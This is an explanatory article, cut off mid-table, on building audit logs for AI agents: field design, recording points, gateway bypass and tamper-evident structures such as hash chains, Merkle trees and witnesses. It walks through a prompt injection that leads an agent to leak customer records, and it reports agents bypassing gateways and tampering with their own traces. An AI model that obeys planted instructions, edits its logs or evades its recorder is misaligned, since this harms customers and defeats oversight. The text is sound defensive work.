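An architecture like this needs agreement between companies, and so far there is none. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The current version is dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027, and describes its field names as placeholders. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) had requested an IETF session aimed at forming a working group,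 but the IETF declined on 6 July.

RFC 8693, by contrast, has been through IETF review and is a Proposed Standard. The two documents do not yet match in every detail. In the draft's sample token, the agent is the subject and the user appears only in the delegation chain, whereas RFC 8693 makes the user the subject. If one of the company's services followed the draft and another followed RFC 8693, a search for Ana as the subject would miss what the agent did for her in the first service. A company can use the "act" claim today and add its own trace ID, but it should expect to rename fields later.

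### Rules that nobody can check

Suppose Ana's company forbids emailing customer records to addresses outside the company. A program can check the full entry for event 6 against this rule and find that the agent broke it, because the attachment contains customer records and the address is outside the company.

If the intent and execution fields omit the recipient, the entry still shows that the agent emailed 40 customer records and that the server accepted the message, but a reviewer can't tell whether the records went to Ana's manager or to a criminal. Adding more entries in the same format would not supply the missing information.

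Nian and colleagues state this as a general proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a program can check mechanically. Checking such a rule against a log has three possible outcomes: comply, violate or undecidable. Let F(π) be the set of fields that rule π requires, and let R(s) be the set of fields about step s that can be recovered from any entry in the log. If F(π) contains a field that is missing from R(s) for every step s that bears on the rule, then π is undecidable. This follows because a rule is, by definition, decidable only if the recovered fields together include all of F(π).

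They concede that the result isn't deep and follows mostly from the definition. Ordinary logic can sometimes give a verdict even when a field is missing. Suppose the rule also required a manager's approval for any mail with customer records. The entry shows that nobody approved event 6, so the agent broke the rule whoever the recipient was. The proposition therefore applies only if F(π) is limited to fields that the verdict depends on.

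Another system may have recorded the missing field. If the mail server logged the recipient and the trace ID links its entry to the agent's, an auditor can still check whether the agent followed the rule. If no system kept the address, later analysis cannot recover it, and adding a recipient field to the log will cover only emails sent after the change.

It makes sense for a company to write down its rules and list the fields each rule needs before it designs its log entries. This works for rules about recipients, approvals and amounts, but not for a rule such as "do not disclose more than the customer needs to know", which calls for judgement even when the log contains the full email. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

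### Finding the right entry

Separate fields also make a log easier to search. To measure how much easier, Bindschaedler and colleagues generated artificial logs of agent activity, planted failures in them and searched for the relevant entries. They compared keyword searches of plain logs with searches of logs that used their eight fields.

In one scenario, a prompt injection led to a destructive command. To find the policy check on that command, the researchers searched the plain log for words related to policy checks and guardrails. They got 79 matches, of which one was correct, for a precision (the share of results that are correct) of 0.013. When they searched for evidence that one agent had delegated the action to another, they got all 13 delegation events in the log, of which one was correct, for a precision of 0.077. With separate fields, precision was 1.0 on all five questions they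 asked about the injection, and the searches missed nothing.

Keyword search scored zero at reconstructing the whole chain of events from the planted document to the damage, because the plain log had no links between events. It did better in another scenario, in which an agent acted on the wrong system, with one correct result out of two.

The size of the advantage is hard to generalise. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, wrote the questions and ran each search once, and they acknowledge that a plain log is a weaker comparison than a mature audit system. The keyword search was also rather crude. It used general terms that appear in many entries, while the search by field used the name of a particular rule. A keyword search for that name might have done much better if the plain log contained it. An analyst could also read 79 entries in a morning. The difference would matter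 more at a company whose agents produce a million entries a week, but the experiment did not test that. The failure to reconstruct the chain is more convincing, because a keyword search cannot find a link that was never recorded.

### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave this reasoning out of their log because, they argue, its format varies between providers and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers from logging it. Kühlewind and Birkholz would allow the reasoning in interaction records when the model exposes it.

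The agent's reasoning could save an investigator a lot of time. Before event 4, Ana's agent might have written that the ticket included a request to collect customer records, which would lead the investigator straight to the planted paragraph. But the agent also writes this text, so investigators should treat it as cautiously as the closing message. It may leave out what prompted the action, and an attacker could tell the agent to give an innocent reason.

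The agent's reasoning is therefore best treated as a lead to check against the ticket and the tool calls. A company has good grounds to keep it for a short time, separately from the main log, if the contract allows it. Without it, an investigation is somewhat slower, but the company can still establish what the agent read and did.

### How much content to keep

David C advises logging the model's full input and output where appropriate, but this can expose personal data. If the log contained all of event 6, it would hold a second copy of 40 customers' records, where security staff and perhaps outside contractors could read them. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the legal principle of collecting no more personal data than necessary, but offer no worked-out solution. Wang and colleagues also list auditing that protects privacy as an open problem.

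Bindschaedler and colleagues keep a short record of each event, which includes a hash of the event's full content. They store the full content elsewhere and can encrypt it. Kühlewind and Birkholz likewise recommend referring to tool outputs by their hashes.

A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is the original, but nobody can reconstruct a document from it. If the stranger's ticket disappeared from the ticket system, an investigator could not recover the planted paragraph from its hash. Hashes also hide short, predictable values poorly, because anyone with a list of likely email addresses can hash each one and compare. And if the recipient is hashed, an investigator again can't tell whether the rule about outside addresses was broken, unless the recorder also notes, when it writes the entry, whether the address belongs to the company.

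The identifiers that link entries are also sensitive. A trace ID lets anyone with access to several services' logs follow what Ana did across all of them. If the agent contacts another company, the delegation chain can reveal the names of the people and programs involved. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest replacing the chain with an opaque identifier at the boundary between the companies.

The size of a log depends mostly on how much content each entry saves. In the Flight Recorder tests, a plain log took 272 bytes per event, and the full system, with its eight fields and protection against tampering, took 512. At 512 bytes each, a million events need about half a gigabyte. If the company instead saved everything the model read before each action, and that averaged 200 kilobytes, a million actions would need 200 gigabytes. Much of that would be repeated text, because an agent usually rereads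 the same instructions and documents at every step. Storing each text once and referring to it by its hash would remove most of the repetition.

A reasonable compromise for event 6 is to record the recipient, the number of customer records and the customers' account numbers in the entry itself. The company can then check the event against its rule and knows which customers to warn. It doesn't need to copy the records, since the customer database already holds them, but it may want the hash to establish exactly which version was sent. The company should keep a full copy of the ticket, because the ticket came from outside, somebody could edit or delete it, and it contains the only instruction that explains the mail.

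## Where to record so that the agent cannot interfere

A full entry for event 6 is of little use if the agent can delete it. The recorder should therefore run under an identity the agent does not hold, and the agent should not have permission to edit or delete entries or to stop the recorder. In a September 2026 preprint, *LLM Agents Can Easily Tamper With Their Own Traces*, Qin, Schmotz and colleagues found that nine of the ten agent set-ups they tested could alter locally stored records of their own work.

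Permission to stop the recorder is easy to overlook. An agent that can end the recorder's process, or turn it off in the settings, can leave a log whose entries are all genuine but which is missing the last hour. Companies can grant this permission by accident, for example by running the agent and the recorder under the same account. Permission to add entries also matters, because an agent that cannot erase event 6 could still surround it with false entries. IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), a draft specification, has the platform that runs the log sign each entry with a key the agent does not control.

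Operating systems have long let administrators restrict who may write to a log file, or mark it so that programs can add lines but not change old ones. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a plain log file without such protection, and that a malicious add-on can overwrite it. Surapani and colleagues report that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logging that resists tampering by the agent systems themselves.

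The easiest way to separate the recorder from the agent is to run it under a different account on the same machine, but this fails once an attacker gains administrator rights there. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that nobody can trust entries written on a machine after an attacker has taken it over completely. A recorder on another machine avoids this problem. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) puts the recorder, the access policy and the keys on a host for which the agent has no credentials.

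### Self-recording and independent recording

The Internet-Draft *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in which each log states whether the agent wrote its own entries (self-recording) or another component wrote them (independent recording). That component could be a gateway, a helper process that intercepts the agent's actions, or an external monitoring system. The first version, from March 2026, did not make this distinction. Sharif added it in the August version after feedback from people who had implemented the format.

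In the draft, who should write the log entries depends on the agent's trust level, which runs from L0 to L4 and describes how well others have verified the agent's identity. At L0 and L1, where the agent has no cryptographic identity or only one it signed itself, it may write its own entries. From L2 upwards, where an outside authority has vouched for the identity, an independent component "should" write them, which in IETF documents allows exceptions for good reasons. When another component writes an entry, the entry "must" identify that component in a field called "recording_component", with no exceptions. If that field is missing, readers should assume that the agent wrote the entry.

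Trust levels are an odd basis for this rule because they measure confidence in who the agent is, while the need for an independent recorder depends on what the agent can do. Under the rule, an agent with a self-signed identity could keep its own log even if it had access to every customer record. Sharif also reasons that an independent component has no incentive to omit or alter entries. That may be true of the software, but the company that runs it may have one after an embarrassing incident.

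The draft also recommends that an independent recorder sign entries with its own key, but its security section accepts only signatures made with the agent's key. The format stores the parameters of a tool call as a hash, so the entry for event 6 would not show the recipient. The draft is one person's proposal and expires on 19 February 2027. A company can already adopt its most useful part, stating in every entry which component wrote it.

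### Five recording points

A recorder's location determines what it can capture. Suppose Ana's agent runs on a company machine and uses a model hosted by an outside provider. The ticket system, customer database and mail server are on the company's internal network, and mail to outsiders leaves through a separate gateway. The table compares five places to record.

| Recording point | Events it would hold | What it misses | Main cost |
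|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | 1 to 8, as the agent's software reports them | Actions of other programs the agent starts; anything the agent alters | Little to run, but updates whenever the agent's software changes |
| Tool gateway | 3 to 7 | Ana's request and the summary, unless they also pass through it; any action that goes around it | Well under a millisecond per call; another service to maintain |
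| Services called | 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, spread over four logs | What the agent had read and why it acted | Collecting the logs and matching their entries |
| Operating system | Connections for 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7; most of the content, if it can read the model traffic | What happens on other machines, including the policy check if it runs elsewhere | About 3% more running time in one test; software with deep access to the machine |
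| Network exit | 6 | Traffic inside the company; the content of encrypted connections | Little for basic connection records, more for decryption |

### The agent's own process

A recorder inside the agent's software can capture the most detail, including Ana's words, the text of the ticket, the call the model proposed and the result. Many agent frameworks include such logging, so switching it on takes almost no effort.

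Logging within the agent's framework does not capture what happens inside another program that the agent starts. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single shell command escapes this kind of logging. The log might show that a tool called "execute script" succeeded, but not which files the script opened or which servers it contacted. This gap would matter little for Ana, whose agent has no command line, but a programming agent does much of its work through one.

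This recorder is also the easiest for the agent to reach. A company should use its log to debug the agent and find leads to investigate, but should confirm anything important against another source.

### The tool gateway

A tool gateway is a separate program that all of an agent's tool calls must pass through. It receives the name of the tool and the arguments, checks them against a policy and writes a log entry. For event 6, it would receive the recipient's address and the attachment before the email was sent. Kodathala's gateway also receives each message from the user, signed with the user's key, so it could record event 1 as well.

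Some gateways only decide whether a call is allowed. By default, Kodathala's gateway returns "allow" or "deny" and leaves the agent's software to carry out the call, so its log would show that the agent had permission to send the mail, but not that the mail server accepted it. An optional setting makes the gateway forward the call itself. Ana's company would need a gateway that forwards calls if it wanted one entry to cover both execution and effects.

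The delay is negligible. Kodathala measured at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, and the recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues took a median of about 0.05 milliseconds per event. Maintenance is a larger burden, since somebody has to connect every tool to the gateway and keep the gateway running. An attacker who takes over the gateway's host controls both the policy and the log.

### The services called

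The identity service, ticket system, database and mail server can each log the requests they receive. Unlike the gateway's log, these logs also include requests that bypass the gateway. If the agent mailed the customer list without going through the gateway, the mail server would still have an entry for message 88213.

These logs show what happened but rarely why. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a deleted file. The user may have wanted it deleted, or planted text may have led the agent to delete it. The mail server's entry would also look the same if Ana had asked the agent to send the customer list to that address.

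A service's log can also have gaps. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a fault that had left some file accesses by its Copilot assistant out of the audit log, as Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) report. Datadog Security Labs found that Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, did not log every administrative action listed in its documentation. Microsoft made a fix that autumn, but two of the four event types that Datadog had reported still did not appear consistently. Customers can't repair such a gap, and may not learn of it unless somebody compares the log with actions known to have happened.

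### The operating system

Every program on a machine must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file, start another program or make a network connection. A recorder at this level therefore captures actions that the agent's framework misses. AgentSight (Zheng et al.) uses eBPF, a Linux kernel facility that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. AgentSight tracks each program the agent starts and any programs those start in turn.

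Kernel events alone don't show what the agent was trying to do, so AgentSight also captures the messages between the agent and its model, at the point where the encryption library handles them as readable text. It then links these messages to the kernel events. A file access probably belongs to a model response if it comes from the agent or one of its descendant processes, follows the response within a fraction of a second, and involves a file name that appeared in the response.

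Zheng and colleagues tested this on a programming agent asked to download and build a project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send a system file to an outside server as if this were a step in the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, covering the whole sequence from the web page to the leak. A second language model then classified the merged record as a likely attack. The test used one planted attack and does not show how often the second model would raise a false alarm, but the recording did not depend on that model.

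The recorder lengthened three programming tasks by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. Each figure comes from only three runs with the recorder and three without. The 4.9% increase was 1.1 seconds on a task of about 23 seconds, and a hosted model's response time can easily vary by that much. The overhead is probably small, but these measurements don't establish it precisely.

For Ana's agent, the kernel events would add little, because the database and the mail server are on other machines. They would show a connection to the mail server at 10:42:07. The captured model traffic would contain the ticket and the proposed email, though the recorder might miss this traffic if the program uses its own encryption library. The method also requires the company to control the machine, so it cannot cover an agent that runs on a provider's servers. If the agent has administrator rights on the machine,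 it may be able to stop the recorder, so the two are no longer separate.

### The network exit

A recorder at the edge of the company's network can log the connections that leave it. For ordinary encrypted web traffic, it can log the destination, time and amount of data, but not the content. A company can decrypt the traffic at this point, but doing so exposes its employees' private communications to whoever runs the recorder.

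Email is easier to record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a mail gateway that logs each delivery to an outside address with the recipient, the time and a hash of every attachment. Such a gateway would record event 6 even if the agent had sent the mail with a program nobody knew it had. It would not record events 3, 4 and 7, which stayed inside the company, or anything in a case like ShadowLeak, where the data left from the provider's servers. Zhao also notes that if the agent shares its mail account with a person, the gateway's log does not show which of them sent a message.

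A company can also record the traffic between the agent's machine and the model provider. Qin and colleagues propose placing a server there that saves each request and response before passing it on. That record would include the text of the ticket and the instruction to send mail, stored where the agent cannot reach it. It would not include exchanges with another model that bypassed the server. The server also saves tool results as the agent's machine sends them, without checking that they are true.

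### Actions that bypass the gateway

A gateway log is complete only if the agent has no other way to act. Kodathala tested two agent frameworks that were connected to a gateway but kept their built-in tools for running commands, handling files and using the web. The model carried out the sensitive action with a built-in tool and never contacted the gateway. This was not necessarily evasion, since a model with two tools for the same job may choose either.

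The resulting log contains no error and no obvious gap. A proof by Zhao applies here. Suppose that one morning Ana's agent sends messages a and b through the gateway, and both are proper. In a second version of that morning, it also sends the customer list, message c, through a built-in tool. The gateway's log contains a and b in both versions, so any procedure that reads only this log must give the same answer for both. If it answers that the agent sent nothing improper, it is wrong about the second version, and if it answers that the agent broke the rules, it is wrong about the first. It can avoid error only by answering that the log is not enough to decide.

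Signatures and hash chains don't help with message c, because they protect only existing entries and message c has none. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and state that completeness is not a goal of their recorder.

An incomplete log can still prove that something happened. If the gateway recorded event 6, missing entries for other actions don't make that record less convincing. Completeness matters when the company wants to say that nothing else happened, for instance when it tells a regulator that the agent leaked the records of only 40 customers.

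Kodathala makes the operator responsible for closing the bypass and offers three measures. A checking program looks for built-in tools left switched on. A restricted network lets the agent's machine send traffic out only through the gateway. A credential broker keeps passwords and tokens on the gateway's side and uses them only after the gateway has approved a call.

The check is the weakest of these, because a software update could switch a tool back on the next day. The network restriction does not depend on the agent's settings, but it has no effect on files on the agent's machine. The broker would be particularly useful in Ana's case, because in event 2 the identity service gives the credential to the agent, which could then present it directly to the mail server. If the gateway held the credential instead, the mail server would reject a direct attempt and could log the refusal, giving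 the company evidence of an attempt that the gateway alone would have missed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also suggest, as future work, using special hardware to prove to an outsider that the gateway is running an unmodified, published version of its code. That would help against an operator who tampers with the gateway. The company would still have to restrict the agent's other tools, because this proof does not cover programs that never call the gateway.

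### Why two independent recorders are worth more than one

With a single recorder, nobody can distinguish an action that never happened from one the recorder missed. A second recorder provides something to compare it with. *Hearsay*, a 2026 preprint by Dai, Yang and colleagues that Zhao cites, reports a small test with 28 omissions and fabrications planted in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

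A mismatch between records shows that something needs explaining, but not what caused it. Zhao constructs a case in which a mail gateway shows four outside emails from an agent's account and the agent's signed log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its usual path, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. The company still knows which message to investigate first.

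The second recorder must fail independently of the first. Suppose each recorder misses 5% of actions. If their failures are unrelated, both miss the same action in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 of cases, or one in 400. If both run on the agent's machine and fail whenever it is overloaded, they may miss the same actions, leaving one in 20 unrecorded. A copy of the first recorder's log cannot serve as the second recorder, because any entry missing from the original will also be missing from the copy.

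Ana's company would do well to record at both the tool gateway and the outgoing mail gateway, with different staff running each under different accounts. The tool gateway would link the email to the ticket and the database query. The mail gateway would record that the message left, even if the agent had bypassed the tool gateway. Reads such as event 4 never reach the mail gateway, so their second record would have to come from the database's own log.

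### When the recorder fails

At some point a disk will fill up or a connection will drop, and the recorder won't be able to write. The company has to choose in advance whether the agent then stops or carries on without a log.

The agent can be stopped only if the recorder writes an entry before the agent acts. For systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and expects a second entry with the outcome. In Ana's case, the first entry would record that the agent was about to mail 40 records to an outside address, and the second that the mail server had accepted the message. If a crash left only the first entry, an investigator would know to check the mail server to find out what happened next.

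Existing designs differ on what to do when part of the logging system fails. The server that Qin and colleagues propose stops passing messages to the model when it cannot record them. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) uses a log that cannot be written as one of the faults for testing whether a system refuses to act. The recorder built by Bindschaedler and colleagues lets the agent continue when the recorder cannot reach the outside service that later helps to prove the log unchanged. This failure is milder because the recorder still writes entries locally.

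If the agent refuses every action when recording fails, a full disk could halt the support desk, and anyone able to flood the log with entries could halt it deliberately. But if the agent carries on, an attacker would have good reason to break the recorder, because nobody would then be watching the agent.

For an agent with permissions like those of Ana's agent, refusing any action that sends or changes something seems the better default. Closing tickets by hand for an hour is a smaller problem for her colleagues than having 40 customer records sent to a stranger, which they can't undo. The agent could still read ordinary tickets, but it should stop reading customer data in bulk, because those reads supply the material for a leak and an investigator would need to know which records it had obtained.

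A company can make refusals rare by giving the recorder local space for entries that it cannot yet send to the main log. At 512 bytes per entry and 1,000 actions a minute, an hour of entries takes up about 31 megabytes. This space must be on the recorder's side, because a queue on the agent's machine would let the agent interfere with the newest entries.

If the agent runs unlogged for a time, the log should show it. Sharif's draft requires a recovery entry that documents the gap once the agent resumes. Under the draft, monitoring systems should also look for sessions without a closing entry and add one that marks the crash. An investigator who knows that the gateway recorded nothing between 10:30 and 11:00 can check the mail server's records for that half-hour instead of assuming that the agent was idle.

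A recorder can also lose entries while appearing to work, and then neither policy takes effect. Jing had several processes write to one log file at once. With two writers, 9.66% of the entries disappeared without an error message, and with eight writers, 31.32% did. Some of the surviving lines were damaged, and a program that read the log skipped them silently unless it counted them separately. These rates describe one implementation, and a mature database would probably do much better. But a company that runs several agents could easily create the same fault with a simple log file. Bindschaedler and colleagues avoid it by passing all entries through a single writer, which also numbers them in order. The gateway should let an action proceed only after that writer confirms that it has saved the entry.

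## How to make changes to the log detectable

Even if the agent cannot edit the log, the recorder's administrators could, and so could an intruder who takes over its host. Suppose an administrator at Ana's company tries to hide the leak by changing the recipient in the entry for event 6 from r.cole@outside.example to the address of Ana's manager. In an ordinary log file, the altered entry would look just like a genuine one.

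A tamper-evident log lets people detect changes afterwards, while a tamper-resistant log makes changes hard to carry out. Cryptography can provide only tamper evidence. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) points out that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting log entries, and that preventing deletion requires hardware such as write-once storage.

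### Hash chains

With SHA-256, a common hash function, a hash is 32 bytes long whatever the size of the data, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash. In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Let eᵢ be the content of entry i, H the hash function and || the joining of two pieces of data end to end. Then

```
hᵢ = H(eᵢ || hᵢ₋₁),   where h₀ is a row of zeros
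```

and entry i stores hᵢ₋₁. If the administrator edits event 6, its recomputed hash no longer matches the copy stored in entry 7. If he deletes event 6, entry 7 refers to a hash that entry 5 does not have. Swapping two entries breaks the chain in the same way.

The check works only if an unchanged entry always produces exactly the same bytes. Two programs may write the same entry with its fields in a different order, which changes the hash and causes a false alarm. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore convert each entry to a binary format with a fixed field order before hashing it. Even a real mismatch shows only that the stored data changed, and the cause could be a failing disk or a dishonest administrator.

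A chain on its own fails to detect two kinds of change. If the administrator deletes the last three events, 6 to 8, events 1 to 5 still form a valid chain, and the log appears to stop after the policy check. The administrator can also edit event 6 and repair the chain, because the hash function is public. They compute the event's new hash and store it in entry 7, then recompute entry 7's hash and store that in entry 8. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves no mismatched hashes.

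Halo-record, a free Python package by Brian Kuan, runs inside an AI agent and writes each tool call, model call, data access and approval to a hash-chained file, according to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*. A company that buys an agent from a vendor can check the vendor's file without a key or an account. The package's own page, *halo-record*, suggests deleting a line from a demonstration log to see that the report detects the deletion.

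The same page warns that an operator "can delete the bad day and re-seal the chain", but says that a chain the operator holds still proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries. When Kuan presented the package on the forum Hacker News in *Show HN*, as brian_kuan, a reader asked why the operator couldn't also edit an entry and re-seal the chain. An operator with the whole file can do this, although the chain exposes careless changes and changes by someone who can reach only part of the file. The agent might be able to do it too, since the recorder runs inside it.

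### Keys that the recorder erases

To stop an intruder from recomputing the chain, the recorder can tag each entry with a message authentication code (MAC), which is computed from the entry and a secret key. Nobody without the key can produce a valid tag. But if the recorder uses the same key for every entry, an intruder who takes over its host will find the key and can make new tags for the whole log.

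Schneier and Kelsey solved this by changing the key after every entry. Without the encryption that their design also includes, and numbered to match Ana's events, the scheme is

```
hᵢ   = H(eᵢ || hᵢ₋₁)     the hash chain, as before
Zᵢ   = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ)       the tag for entry i, made with key Aᵢ
Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)             the next key; the recorder then erases Aᵢ
```

A trusted machine elsewhere keeps the first key, A₁, from which it can compute all the others and check every tag. An intruder who breaks in after event 8 finds only A₉. He would need A₆ to give an altered event 6 a valid tag, and he could get it only by running the hash function backwards. Such keys are called forward-secure. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with first defining the protection these keys give a log.

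The recorder must actually erase each key. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who arrives after the recorder writes an entry, but before it replaces the key, can still falsify that entry. They also derive a separate encryption key for each entry from Aᵢ, so the intruder cannot read entries written before he arrived. This would matter to Ana's company if its log held customers' details. The trusted machine can give a reviewer the encryption key for a single entry, which lets the reviewer read that entry but not change it.

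Ma and Tsudik found two gaps in the scheme. The first is again at the end of the log, where an intruder has most reason to interfere because the newest entries may show how he got in. If he deletes events 6 to 8, the tags on events 1 to 5 remain valid. He can't add to the shortened log, because the next entry would need a tag made with A₆, but if he leaves it as it is, the agent will seem to have gone idle. The trusted machine can detect the deletion only if it has a record of how many entries there should be or requires a closing entry. Schneier and Kelsey's recorder writes a closing entry when it finishes a log and then erases its last key, so nobody can later forge an earlier ending.

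The second gap arises if the trusted machine checks only the newest tag. Suppose the intruder edits event 6, recomputes the chain up to event 8 and leaves the old tags in place. He has A₉, so he can then add a ninth entry with a valid tag. A reviewer who recomputes the chain finds no break, and the trusted machine finds that the newest tag is valid. Checking the tag on event 6 would have revealed the mismatch, so a company that uses this scheme should check every tag.

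Ma and Tsudik propose closing both gaps by merging each new tag into one combined tag for the whole log and erasing the separate tags. An intruder who deletes the last three entries cannot remove their contribution from the combined tag. But in the basic version, checking a single entry requires checking every entry in the log.

Forward-secure keys also do not protect the log from anyone who holds A₁, since that person can compute every key and remake every tag. The scheme does not stop the administrator from hiding event 6 if he also runs the trusted machine. The company also could not give A₁ to a regulator as proof of its honesty, because a regulator who could check the tags could also forge them.

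### Merkle trees

An outsider may want to check only one entry in a log. For example, one of the 40 customers could reasonably ask for proof that the company's log contains event 6, but the rest of the log concerns other people. With a hash chain, that customer would need every later entry, or at least its hash. Crosby and Wallach estimate in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that a log of 80 million events contains a given one. Their prototype did this with 3 kilobytes.

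They used a form of Merkle tree, in which a program hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. For Ana's eight events the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
          h(1-4)              h(5-8)
         /      \            /      \
     h(1-2)   h(3-4)     h(5-6)   h(7-8)
     /   \    /   \      /   \    /   \
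    1     2  3     4    5     6  7     8
```

Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* explains that changing one record changes a hash at every level above it. If the administrator alters event 6, then h(5-6), h(5-8) and the root all change.

To prove that event 6 is in the log, the company gives the customer the entry and the hashes of event 5, events 7-8 and events 1-4. The customer hashes event 6, combines the result with the hash of event 5 to get h(5-6), combines that with h(7-8) to get h(5-8), and combines that with h(1-4) to get the root. If the result matches a root the customer already trusts, the entry is in the log at that position. The three hashes take 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one hash, so a log of a million entries needs about 20, or 640 bytes.

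The best-known logs of this kind record the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. A website's owner can search these logs for certificates they never requested. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives the exact rules for arranging a log's entries in a tree of hashes. If the number of entries, n, is not a power of two, the left branch takes the first k entries, where k is the largest power of two below n, and the right branch takes the rest. One byte is added in front of an entry before hashing it, and a different byte in front of a pair of hashes, so that no one can present a pair of hashes as an entry.

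Bindschaedler and colleagues store the full content of events outside the log and can encrypt each event's content with its own key. An auditor who wants to examine three events out of a thousand receives only three keys and three proofs. But the recorder derives the keys for a batch of events from one batch key, so anyone who obtains that key, for instance through a court order, can read the entire batch.

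### Checkpoints

The administrator can still edit event 6 and compute a new root for the tree. The customer can detect this only if he has a root from before the edit, so the company has to commit to a root before anyone has a reason to change the log. It does this with a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's length and root hash at one moment. The public key that verifies a digital signature can't be used to forge one, unlike the key for a MAC, so the company can give its checkpoints to anyone to verify.

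Suppose the recorder signs one checkpoint after event 6 and another after event 8. Someone who holds both can ask for a consistency proof, which shows that the longer log begins with exactly the same entries as the shorter one. This proof consists of the three hashes h(5-6), h(7-8) and h(1-4) in Laurie and colleagues' method.

1. Combining h(1-4) with h(5-6) must give the root in the six-entry checkpoint.
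2. Combining h(5-6) with h(7-8), and then h(1-4) with the result, must give the root in the eight-entry checkpoint.

If the administrator altered event 6 between the two checkpoints, h(5-6) differs between the old tree and the new one, so no single value can satisfy both steps. The person checking doesn't need to see any of the entries. A proof for a log of n entries contains at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 1 hashes, or at most 21 for a million entries.

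Checkpoints also expose a shortened log. If the company has signed a statement that its log has eight entries, it cannot later produce five and say that there were never more. It also cannot replace entries 6 to 8 with three harmless ones, because the new log would have the right length but the wrong root.

Entries written since the last checkpoint do not yet have this protection. If the company signs a checkpoint every hour on the hour, event 6, at 10:42:07, is not covered until 11:00, and an intruder who arrives at 10:50 has ten minutes to change it. Forward-secure keys prevent him from making a valid tag for an altered event 6, but he could still delete that entry and everything after it. A company that worries about intruders as well as its own staff should therefore use both forward-secure keys and checkpoints, with a checkpoint every minute or so. The recorder then has to sign only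 once a minute, which helps because signing takes the most computation. Crosby and Wallach's prototype signed a new commitment for every event and handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core. It reached 10,500 when the signing took place elsewhere.

### Witnesses

A checkpoint is of little use if only the company keeps it, because the administrator could throw it away and sign a new one for the altered log. A company could also keep two logs, one with event 6 for the regulator and one without it for customers. Each would have its own checkpoints and pass every consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can show different people different versions, and conclude that users of their design must treat each log as a trusted third party.

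People can detect that a company has shown them different versions of its log by comparing the checkpoints they received. If the regulator and a customer hold checkpoints for the same log length but with different roots, the company's own signatures prove that it made two versions. Crosby and Wallach require whoever sends an event to the log to pass the resulting commitment on to auditors at once. Somebody has to check every commitment, and at least one auditor must be honest. Alternatively, the log can publish its commitments where everyone sees the same ones. Crosby and Wallach also stress that tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log.

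A witness is an independent party that checks each new checkpoint against the last one it accepted. When the company sends a new checkpoint, the witness asks for a consistency proof between the two. If the proof is valid, the witness stores the new checkpoint and may add its own signature. It doesn't need access to the entries, so a witness for Ana's company would learn how many events the log contains but nothing about the customers.

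Halo-record has a simple version of this, a witness that stores only the number of records and the hash of the latest one. Anyone may run it, but Help Net Security notes that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customers. Kuan hopes to fund the project by hosting a witness himself, but a reader on Hacker News objected that no well-known organisation was offering one. Another reader suggested sending customers the log entries as they are written, which would make each customer a witness. That would suit a vendor whose customers each have their own log. Ana's company could not send its customers entries about one another, but it could send them checkpoints.

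A witness can show that an entry present at the last checkpoint is now missing, but it cannot reveal an action that the recorder never wrote down. The *halo-record* page's claim that a witness establishes completeness is therefore too strong.

Companies can get some of the same benefit from logs they already keep. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines regularly record the latest hash of each other's logs in their own. At Ana's company, the mail gateway's log could hold the tool gateway's hash from 10:43. An administrator who rewrote the tool gateway's log would have to persuade the colleague in charge of the mail gateway to rewrite its log too. This costs a company almost nothing and is a good defence against one dishonest employee, but not against management that wants both logs changed.

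### How well it worked in tests

The Flight Recorder of Bindschaedler and colleagues combines most of these methods. It chains all events and builds a Merkle tree over each batch, which in their tests contained 100 events. It then links the batches. If Mₜ is the root of batch t, the recorder computes

```
Rₜ = H(Mₜ || Rₜ₋₁)
```

and publishes Rₜ outside its own control, a step known as anchoring. Someone who deletes a whole batch leaves the next one referring to a value that no longer exists.

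The researchers generated a synthetic log of 10,000 events and tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They edited entries, deleted them and swapped adjacent ones. They also created forks, in which a second version of the log shares its beginning with the first and then diverges. The table shows at how many of the ten positions each design detected the change.

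| Change | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and outside anchor |
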